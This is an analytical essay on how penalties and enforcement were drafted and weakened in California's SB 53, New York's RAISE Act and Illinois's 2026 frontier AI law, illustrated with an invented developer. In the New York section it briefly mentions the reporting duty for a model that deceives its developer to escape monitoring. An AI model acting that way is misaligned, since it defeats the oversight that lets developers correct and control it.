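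The third item narrowed in September because the definition of an incident narrowed. The July text made any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) a reportable incident, but the final law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. A company that didn't report a theft would therefore ordinarily owe no penalty until someone was hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could remove its safeguards through training.

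Only large developers face civil penalties, although smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report on each model and report incidents. The committee's July amendments set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million, and the September text raised it to $500 million. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build powerful and risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

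The state does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. The good-faith exemption covers only false or misleading statements, so a company that missed the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident through an honest mistake would still have violated the law, though its honesty would presumably make the violation less severe.

The law does not define severity, so we can only presume what it covers. The July tiers required a judge to consider knowledge and danger. Under the final clause, the judge decides whether those factors matter, and whether to consider the company's wealth, its past violations or how quickly it admitted the violation. A company's lawyers would surely argue that an undefined term cannot justify the full $1 million penalty.

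### One lie or three?

The maximum applies "per violation", but the law has no rule for counting violations. Tallow AI, the invented company that misreported its outside tests, might make the false claim in its report on the model, in a summary on its website and in a letter to the state. That could count as one violation or three, so Tallow's maximum penalty could be $1 million or $3 million. If its framework promised monthly safety tests and it ran none for a year, that could count as one violation or twelve.

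California's courts have had to decide how to count violations before. In *Jayhill* (1973), a case about salesmen who misled people into buying encyclopaedias, the state's Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false pitch, not the false statements in it. The penalty there was at most $2,500 per violation. Counting every reader of a safety report, at up to $1 million each, would produce absurd totals, so a court would probably choose a narrower unit, perhaps documents, separate false claims or separate decisions to deceive. That choice could affect the total penalty more than the $1 million ceiling does, and a company deciding how much care to take cannot know in advance which unit a court will choose.

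The clause also does not mention injunctions, which SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek along with damages and legal costs. The attorney general might still obtain one under California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. SB 53 would not prevent this, because it expressly preserves existing remedies under other laws.

### How a company's own promises become binding

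The fourth item on the list is the most unusual part of the law. California lets each developer decide how to test its models and when a model is too dangerous to release, but requires the developer to publish those decisions and follow them.

Suppose that Tallow's framework promises not to release a model that could help with biological weapons until two outside teams have tested its safeguards. Before SB 53, Tallow could have dropped the second test to meet a launch date, and its critics could have done little about it. Now the attorney general can sue. The state would have to show only what Tallow had promised and what it did, not that the second test was necessary or that the model was dangerous. Lawyers can prove that without settling any scientific dispute, which suits an office with few AI specialists.

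The September rewrite weakened much of the bill but strengthened this part. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. The final law adds the words "comply with" and names failure to comply as a ground for a penalty. In its letter, Anthropic listed among the bill's merits that companies would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties".

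This approach is weak because each company writes its own promises. Tallow could protect itself by replacing "two outside teams will test the safeguards" with "we consider outside testing where appropriate", which would be almost impossible to break. The July text required a protocol to describe the company's procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, and it drops the auditors who would have pointed out vague wording.

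Something similar happened with online privacy in the United States. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, accused the website host GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used its members' personal information. The agency has since brought many cases against companies that broke their privacy promises. Lawyers adapted by writing privacy policies broad enough to permit nearly anything. AI developers have some reason not to go that far, because customers, employees and journalists read safety frameworks more closely than most people read privacy policies. But a developer that makes precise promises now takes a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids.

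A developer can also change its promises, but it must publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and explain the change. The law does not specify whether the new version can take effect before it is published. If it can, Tallow could drop the second test on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general would argue that the published framework was still binding. That seems the better reading, since the law requires the company to publish the same framework it has to follow.

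### Who asked for what

The committee's September analysis says the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and lists thirteen changes without saying who wanted each one. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits and why, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

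The remaining evidence is the letters, which show what companies requested but not what persuaded anyone. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition made the most requests. In July it objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. By September the bill no longer included that power and instead had the Department of Technology advise the legislature on definitions. The coalition also objected to classing contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, but suggested covering them under a different label. The September text removed contractors from those rules altogether. The coalition also wanted developers to be able to rely on the model cards they already publish, and the final law accepts a model card that contains the required information.

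The coalition got part of what it wanted on false statements. It had asked for a ban that covered only intentional falsehoods, or at least only intentional or reckless ones. The September text instead added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The coalition did not get its 60-day period for fixing violations, and in September it still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. It did not propose a $1 million ceiling in any of its quoted letters, and in September it called even that amount excessive.

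Individual developers took different positions. Anthropic's endorsement letter describes the confidential reports on internal use of models that the September changes introduced, so it came after those changes. The company argued that without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The $100 million figure in the July amendments also came from Anthropic, which had mentioned it as a revenue threshold in its own proposal for transparency rules. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that California treat companies following federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final law allows this only for incident reporting, and only under federal standards at least roughly as strict as California's. Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation.

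The role of the governor's office is harder to judge. Mebust named it among the participants, and Wiener had reason to accommodate Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill and could veto this one. But no published letter or statement ties Newsom's staff to the lower penalty ceiling or the removal of the audit requirement.

The three sponsors, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, supported the bill throughout. In July the Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. This argument was a good way to reassure legislators, but it also weakens the case for a low cap on fines. If honest companies already do nearly everything the law requires, a large fine for knowing violations would rarely threaten them.

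In the letters that the committee quoted, neither the coalition nor Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had attacked SB 1047's penalties, raised criminal liability, which SB 53 did not impose. Without the threat of prison, the bill was harder to caricature, but the dispute over penalties continued, shifting to the size of the fines and the right to fix mistakes.

### Was it sound drafting or a concession?

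Defenders of SB 53 say that a state should not write detailed safety rules for a technology it does not yet understand. Woodside, who said that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be", called the law "evidence-generating policy". Companies disclose how they manage risk, the state learns from the disclosures, and later laws can be more precise. Developers and researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, so any test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2027. The case against criminal penalties is even stronger, because a crime has to be clearly defined and nobody could have written a clear definition of unsafe training.

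Critics can point to the timetable, which makes the late cuts look much more like concessions than like caution about evidence. Legislators had already accepted the argument that the science was immature in July, when they chose disclosure over safety rules and gave auditing more than four years to develop. The committee's July version still had audits and a $10 million penalty for the worst repeat offenders. Both were gone by 5 September, although nothing about the science had changed in those seven weeks. The working group, whose advice the bill was meant to follow, had called outside assessment "essential".

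The decision to leave out a criminal clause came before that bargaining began, so it needs a different explanation. Wiener had said in 2024 that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government, and he may have kept to that view. He may also have wanted to avoid another summer of arguments about jailing researchers. Either reason would explain the July text, even if no company asked for the omission.

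The scientific argument is also a poor reason for leaving out a narrow crime of lying about past events. A court can check the testers' report to see whether they found that Tallow's model helped with biological weapons, as easily as it can decide whether a restaurant forged a hygiene certificate. Under SB 53, Tallow could owe at most $1 million for one lie about that finding, even if its chief technology officer had the testers' report open in front of her when she approved the false statement.

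According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states. New York's governor had not yet decided then whether to sign a bill with fines of up to $30 million.

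## The RAISE Act (New York, 2025–2026): how the fines were cut before the law took effect

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December, but only after legislators had agreed to replace it. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. No version of the bill contained a criminal penalty or a right for the public to sue, although legislators removed a limited right for employees to go to court three days before the bill passed.

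### From percentages to fixed sums

Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, and Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored the bill. Their first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dates from 27 March 2025. It shares much with the final version of California's SB 1047, including terms such as "critical harm" and an almost identical rule telling courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. The sponsors therefore probably worked from a text that had already lost its perjury clause, which would explain why theirs never had one. Every version uses the word "crime", but only to describe things an AI model might do that would be crimes if a person did them.

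The fines also resembled SB 1047's, but the percentages were half as high, at up to 5 per cent of computing costs for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. The New York percentages applied to the combined cost of training all of a developer's frontier models, whereas SB 1047 counted only the model in question. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on such training, so the maximum fine for a first violation was at least $5 million. A developer that had spent $1 billion could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for the next.

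On 3 June, the legislature amended the bill to replace the percentages with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The old formula gave the same maximums for a developer that had spent $200 million on training. The change therefore raised the maximums for developers that had spent less and lowered them for those that had spent more, six months before Hochul proposed any changes. Convenience may have been one reason, since the percentages depended on a cost figure that each developer had to report every year, and the same amendments dropped that requirement.

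| Text | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue for it | Employee remedy | Words on private rights of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 27 March 2025 | 5% of total training compute cost; 15% for later violations | Attorney general | Employee can seek a temporary injunction; up to $10,000 per violation if the attorney general sues | None |
| Amended, 3 June 2025 | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | Attorney general | Same | None |
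| Passed, 12 June 2025 | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | Attorney general | None | Creates no private right |
| Signed, 19 December 2025 | Same as passed | Attorney general | None | Creates no private right |
| Chapter amendment, signed 27 March 2026 | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | None | Creates no private right |

### The employees' right to go to court

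The first text barred developers from punishing employees who warned the company or the attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company wasn't breaking any law. Suppose a researcher at Tallow AI, the invented company that lied about its outside tests, had told the attorney general what the testers found, and Tallow had fired her. She could have asked a court for a temporary order, perhaps one giving her job back while the case continued. If the attorney general also sued, the court could have made Tallow pay her up to $10,000. Her right to seek the order was a narrow private right of action.

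The New York State Senate kept these protections in the 3 June amendments, but the next round, on 9 June, deleted them, along with annual outside audits and the rule about corporate structures. New York already had a general whistleblower law that lets workers sue over retaliation, so the sponsors may have thought a second one unnecessary.

The version that passed, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), added a sentence saying that the act created no private right of action. Earlier versions did not mention one, and New York courts occasionally infer a right to sue from such laws. In *Sheehy* (1989), the state's highest court asked whether the legislature had meant the law to benefit people like the plaintiff, whether private suits would promote its purpose, and whether they would fit the way the legislature wanted it enforced. Tallow's poisoning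 victims might have passed the first two tests but would probably have failed the third, because the bill gave enforcement to the attorney general. The argument for an implied right to sue was therefore weak, and the public lost little when the new sentence ruled it out.

### How a governor rewrites a bill that has passed

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it, so in practice governors get changes by threatening a veto. The legislature finishes most of its work in June and sends bills to the governor over the following months. The RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul on 9 December, according to the legislative tracker Open States, and she then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. During that period, the governor can send a bill's sponsors a marked-up copy, known as a redline. The governor can veto the bill if the sponsors refuse the changes.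 If they accept, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature makes the changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment, when it returns in January.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The RAISE Act passed by more than that in June, 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act*. But New York legislators rarely override vetoes, and many who will vote for a popular bill don't want a public fight with a governor of their own party.

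Hochul's redline replaced the entire bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). David Dayen, the editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the redline capped fines at $1 million for any violation, first or repeated. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) described a stalemate in which legislators considered California's text too weak to accept.

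Lawmakers won back some of what they had lost. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days, a requirement for detailed safety frameworks, and a new state office. The talks also restored the higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Hochul then signed the original bill with a memo in which she complained of its "broad compliance obligations" and set out the agreed changes. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," she wrote, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

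This made the new law easy to misread. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gave the fines as $1 million and $3 million, the amounts in the deal, but the text Hochul had signed that day still contained the higher fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

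The higher fines would have stayed if the legislature had not passed the second bill. The San Francisco Public Press gave the bill's deadline as 19 March 2026, when the original law was due to take effect. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Going by the dates alone, the original law and its $10 million fines seem to have been in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the start to 1 January 2027.

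The process suits opponents who have lost the vote in the legislature, because they then have about six months to persuade one governor instead of majorities in two houses. Governors don't publish their redlines, so nobody has to defend each change at a hearing. The sponsors then have to choose between a weaker law and possibly no law. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that the trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied the legislature against the RAISE Act without success and then turned to Hochul.

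### The old penalty section and the new one

The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole law. The penalty section moved from section 1422 to section 1427. It now takes its list of violations from SB 53 and several other features from the old law.

| | Section 1422, signed December 2025 | Section 1427, signed March 2026 | Where the new wording comes from |
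|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | SB 53 |
| Later violations | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million | Old law's threefold increase |
| Conduct covered | Any breach of the developer's duties | Four listed failures | SB 53, almost word for word |
| Injunctions | Attorney general can seek one | Not mentioned | SB 53 |
| Private right of action | Creates none | Creates none | Old law |
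| Developer can blame someone else for the harm | Yes | Yes | Old law |

The narrower list of violations probably matters more than the 90 per cent cut in the fines, which accounts of the amendment usually emphasise. The old law banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought $10 million and asked a judge to stop the release. The new law has no such ban, so it sets no fine for that conduct. If Tallow's model could help someone poison a city's water supply, the old law would have let the attorney general sue over its release. Under the new law, the state would have to base a penalty on something else, such as the false report.

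The amendment made false reports easier to punish. The old law banned only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading. The new one copies SB 53's broader ban, which also covers careless falsehoods. But the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a deliberate lie, along with the other fines.

Both versions are unclear about what counts as a "subsequent" violation. A court could find that Tallow committed three violations because it made its false claim in three documents. If the second and third counted as subsequent, the maximum total would be $70 million under the old version and $7 million under the new one. If a violation is subsequent only once a court has punished an earlier one, the maximum totals would be $30 million and $3 million.

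### What Hochul and the sponsors said about the fines

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) lists the penalties among the main changes Hochul negotiated and says she "pressed substantially downward" on them. She did not publicize this. In her announcement, she said the law was "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols", according to CIO Dive, and praised the "unified benchmark" it created with California. Her complaint about the original bill, in her memo, was that it lacked "adequate specificity", which is a better reason for dropping the ban on unreasonable risk than for lowering the maximum fine.

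The sponsors also said little about the fines. Bores told City & State that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Both had good reason to talk about the reporting deadline and the new office, which went further than California's law. In January, Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's staff would not depart from the Californian model and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view".

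Bores had come closest to arguing for large fines in October, before the negotiations. He told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that companies had an "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut" on safety and that the law should counteract it.

### Who lobbied, and with how much money

Of the 79 letters to legislators that the San Francisco Public Press counted, 73 supported the bill. Opponents spent more heavily on trying to persuade the governor and the public. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms in 2025, and had spent more than $100,000 since the start of June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google ads about the RAISE Act that appeared more than six million times.

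A separate group of technology companies and universities spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads against the bill, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Bloomberg Government reported in *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one.

Hochul was running for re-election in 2026, and both supporters and opponents of the bill helped her raise money. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the industry association Tech:NYC also held fundraisers for her. Dayen reported that some of his sources thought she had held off on the bill to raise as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to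 turn the RAISE Act* that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions".

The redline gave Tech:NYC much of what it wanted. The association had called for a law closer to California's, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final deal as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the association had asked. None of this reporting identifies anyone who requested a $1 million maximum. Most likely, companies pressed for California's law as a whole, at a time when the White House was also threatening state AI laws, and New York adopted the $1 million maximum because it was part of that law.

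### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Bores announced his run for Congress in October, and the group targeted him because of the RAISE Act. It released its first attack ad in December, the same week as Hochul's redline, claiming that his bill would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe".

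The primary election was still more than six months away, and Lapowsky suggested that the timing was partly meant to influence Hochul. A source who had seen the redline offered Lapowsky a guess: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul had sent the redline by the Tuesday of that week, so she had probably decided on her proposal before many voters saw the ad, though she already knew that the group had money and was willing to spend it.

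Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores by mid-June 2026, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that such spending would deter other legislators from regulating the industry. By the end of the race, the group had spent about $8 million against him, while groups favouring AI safety rules, including one with money from Anthropic, had spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

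Bores lost the primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result does not prove that the attacks on Bores worked. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. An advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Leading the Future had not publicly celebrated Bores's defeat.

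Nearly all of the $8 million must have come too late to affect the fines, since Hochul and the sponsors had made their deal in December. The money may instead affect the next bill. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores likewise said that some of the world's most powerful people had "wanted to make me an example".

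### What the new state office adds

The bill that passed in June sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. It also let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Under the final law, incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department, which regulates banks and insurers, has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. The attorney general no longer has a specific right to the unredacted protocol and would have to rely on the general power to investigate.

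In return, the state gets a permanent staff to read what developers send. Large developers will send the office confidential summaries, usually every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Suppose Tallow admits in its summary that its model helps with toxins but denies it in its public report. The office could notice the contradiction and send the summary to the attorney general, who might otherwise never learn of it. Large developers have to pay the office's running costs.

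The office can also write regulations, and the law suggests that it consider requiring copies of safety frameworks or more information after incidents. This could expand what the attorney general can seek penalties for, because the penalty section covers failing to submit a document that the law requires. If the office required a new report, a large developer that didn't file it could arguably owe up to $1 million, without another vote in the legislature.

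The office's own fines are much smaller. A large developer must have a current registration filing to build or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. A company that ignored this duty would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

### Too much power, or too little?

*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that the bill the legislature passed in June gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk, with no examples or probability thresholds to limit it. The paper also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who supported regulation but found some of the bill's definitions overly broad or unclear.

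The attorney general could only have alleged that a risk was unreasonable, and a judge would have decided whether it was. But a company choosing whether to release a model would have had to predict both of their judgments, with $10 million or more at stake. Reason estimated the fines at $5 million to $15 million per violation. That range fits the percentages in the March text but not the bill that passed, so Reason understated its own case.

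The amendment deleted the ban, which addressed the complaint about unreasonable risk. The broader complaint about unelected officials still applies, because the new office can write rules that the June bill would not have allowed it to write.

Critics on the other side thought the rewrite left very little of the bill. Before Hochul signed, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, urged her to approve the bill as passed (*New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push*, 2025). One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. Large developers already had the same duties in California, so copying SB 53 would mainly give a second attorney general the power to punish them. That power still has some value, because New York can sue if California decides not to, and a developer whose false report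 breaks both laws could be fined up to $1 million in each state.

The San Francisco Public Press focused on incident reports. The June bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, as in California, they must report a theft only if it causes death or injury. The newspaper argued that this turned an early warning system into a record of disasters. That is a little too strong, because developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But the criticism about stolen weights is fair, and keeping the larger fines would not have fixed this problem. The new office might restore some of the early warning through its regulations, though developers would probably argue that it cannot demand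 reports the legislature chose to leave out.

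## Illinois (2026): the third state law and the pressure for uniform rules

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. Its penalty section combines California's list of punishable failures and instruction to set the fine by severity with New York's $3 million maximum for later violations and sentence ruling out private suits. The one punishable failure Illinois added is going without an independent audit. Only the attorney general can sue, and any penalties go into a fund tied to that office.

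### An audit that other states can read

From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and honest statements. Legislators in California and New York had cut annual audits from their bills before passing them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state.

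Tallow AI, the invented company that lied about its outside tests, would probably fear the auditor more than the fine. The auditor would have a right to see what the testers wrote and would check whether Tallow had complied with the ban on false statements. If an honest auditor reported that Tallow's statements contradicted the test results, the attorneys general of California and New York could read the findings online and sue under their own laws, even though those laws require no audit.

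The audit duty has weak points. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would owe at most $1 million for a first violation. The lead auditor must sign the report, but not under penalty of perjury, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor who lies, although the final text of SB 1047 did. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers to see the redacted material.

The duty to have a framework also does not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During 2027 the attorney general can act on false statements, missing model reports and unreported incidents, but would find it harder to sue a company for breaking its own framework. The attorney general might argue that a framework published for California counts, because the penalty section covers any failure by a large developer to comply with "its own" framework.

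| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishable failures | Four | The same four | The same four, plus missing an audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| What the act lets an employee win after retaliation | Injunction and attorneys' fees | Nothing | Job back, back pay, damages and a $10,000 penalty |

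The employee remedies come from an older statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act*, which SB 315 amends to cover people who disclose violations of the AI law. The act also makes retaliation a misdemeanour. If Tallow fired a researcher for telling the state what the testers had found, she could sue and a prosecutor could charge the company. The amendment widens the crime only slightly, because the act already protected workers who reported any breach of state law to a government agency. Oddly, neither statute makes it a crime to publish a false safety report, even though it is a crime to punish an employee for exposing one.

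### The bill that would have blocked lawsuits

Earlier in the year, on 4 February, Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had filed a very different bill, SB 3444. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), it would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To count as critical, a harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

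SB 3444 would have gone much further than denying a private right of action, because it would also have removed existing negligence claims for the largest disasters. The six people poisoned with the help of Tallow's model could still have sued the company for negligence, because six is below the threshold, but the victims of an attack that killed 200 would have had to prove recklessness. They might have proved it against Tallow, whose chief technology officer had read the testers' findings, but a company that had only tested its model badly might have owed them nothing.

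Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's lobbyist Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Two law professors Munis interviewed were unpersuaded. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are not usually judged by whether they acted intentionally or recklessly, and Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

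Anthropic backed SB 3261, which combined frontier safety with child protection and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* also lists outside audits, civil penalties and rule-making power for the attorney general. Another bill, SB 3312, had the same title as the eventual act and stayed closer to California's law, including by having a state technology department review the definitions (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*). SB 315 looks like SB 3312 with SB 3261's audits added, but it lacks SB 3261's liability for harm to children and rule-making power for the attorney general.

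### From placeholder to law in eight weeks

SB 315 had existed since January 2025 as a placeholder, a nearly empty bill that legislators can fill later. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed its first AI text on 11 May 2026 and three more amendments over the next ten days, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Cunningham, who had wanted to limit developers' liability, became a co-sponsor, as did the Republican leaders of both chambers.

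OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been on opposite sides in April, both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill within days of the first AI text. The company later wrote in a Daily Herald opinion piece that it had engaged with policymakers "as the bill took shape". Nathan Calvin, who had summarised the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and now works for the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" and told Politico he would have expected the company to push for a version without audits.

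On the day the House passed the bill, Pritzker announced that he would sign it, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026). An Illinois governor can send a bill back to the legislature with specific changes, but Pritzker did not. The companies had given their views before the vote, so there was no later rewrite like New York's in December.

Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the act, commented on its fines at the signing. He said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", though he called it a beginning.

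### Why companies wanted the laws to match

A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so it has good reason to want one set of duties. Opponents of state regulation make the same point about other AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that Colorado's 2024 law forces national firms to either re-engineer their systems for one state or withdraw features everywhere.

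OpenAI wants large states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, a strategy that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists secured near-identical state laws while Congress failed to pass a federal law. Privacy advocates disliked those state laws largely because they prevented people from suing over violations.

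This is suggestive evidence about why the laws don't allow private suits. In the model Lehane chose, uniform rules and government-only enforcement had spread together. But he also said that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, and the interview does not quote him asking any state to rule out private suits.

Lehane was more open about governors, saying that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through Newsom and Hochul, who worried about losing AI business. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Lehane's account fits what happened in New York, though lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

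After Pritzker signed the law, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed the elements that other states should copy: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. Lehane warned that adding much more risked "policy creep". The list does not mention penalties or who should seek them. A state that wanted only those elements would still have to decide how to punish a company that ignored them, but it could avoid that decision by copying the whole law.

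Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they amount to a national compliance standard, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". A developer that can satisfy Illinois should find most of the other states' duties easy to meet, but it will still have to file with three agencies, and three attorneys general can sue it.

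### What Washington threatened

Companies also had a chance of escaping state rules altogether through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, a week before Wiener added safety duties to SB 53. Later that year, supporters of pre-emption failed to get it into the annual defence bill.

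President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override many state AI rules.

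The executive order cannot repeal state statutes, but it can make them expensive to defend. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the order's main objection, which is that companies will face a patchwork of 50 different regimes. The three state laws are too similar to be a good example of such a patchwork. They also give Congress a model it could adopt rather than preempt, and one federal bill contains similar reporting duties.

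Illinois drafters planned for a federal law by letting a developer comply with the act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. California allows this only for incident reporting. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it is unclear whether the Illinois option would reduce the risk of a federal challenge.

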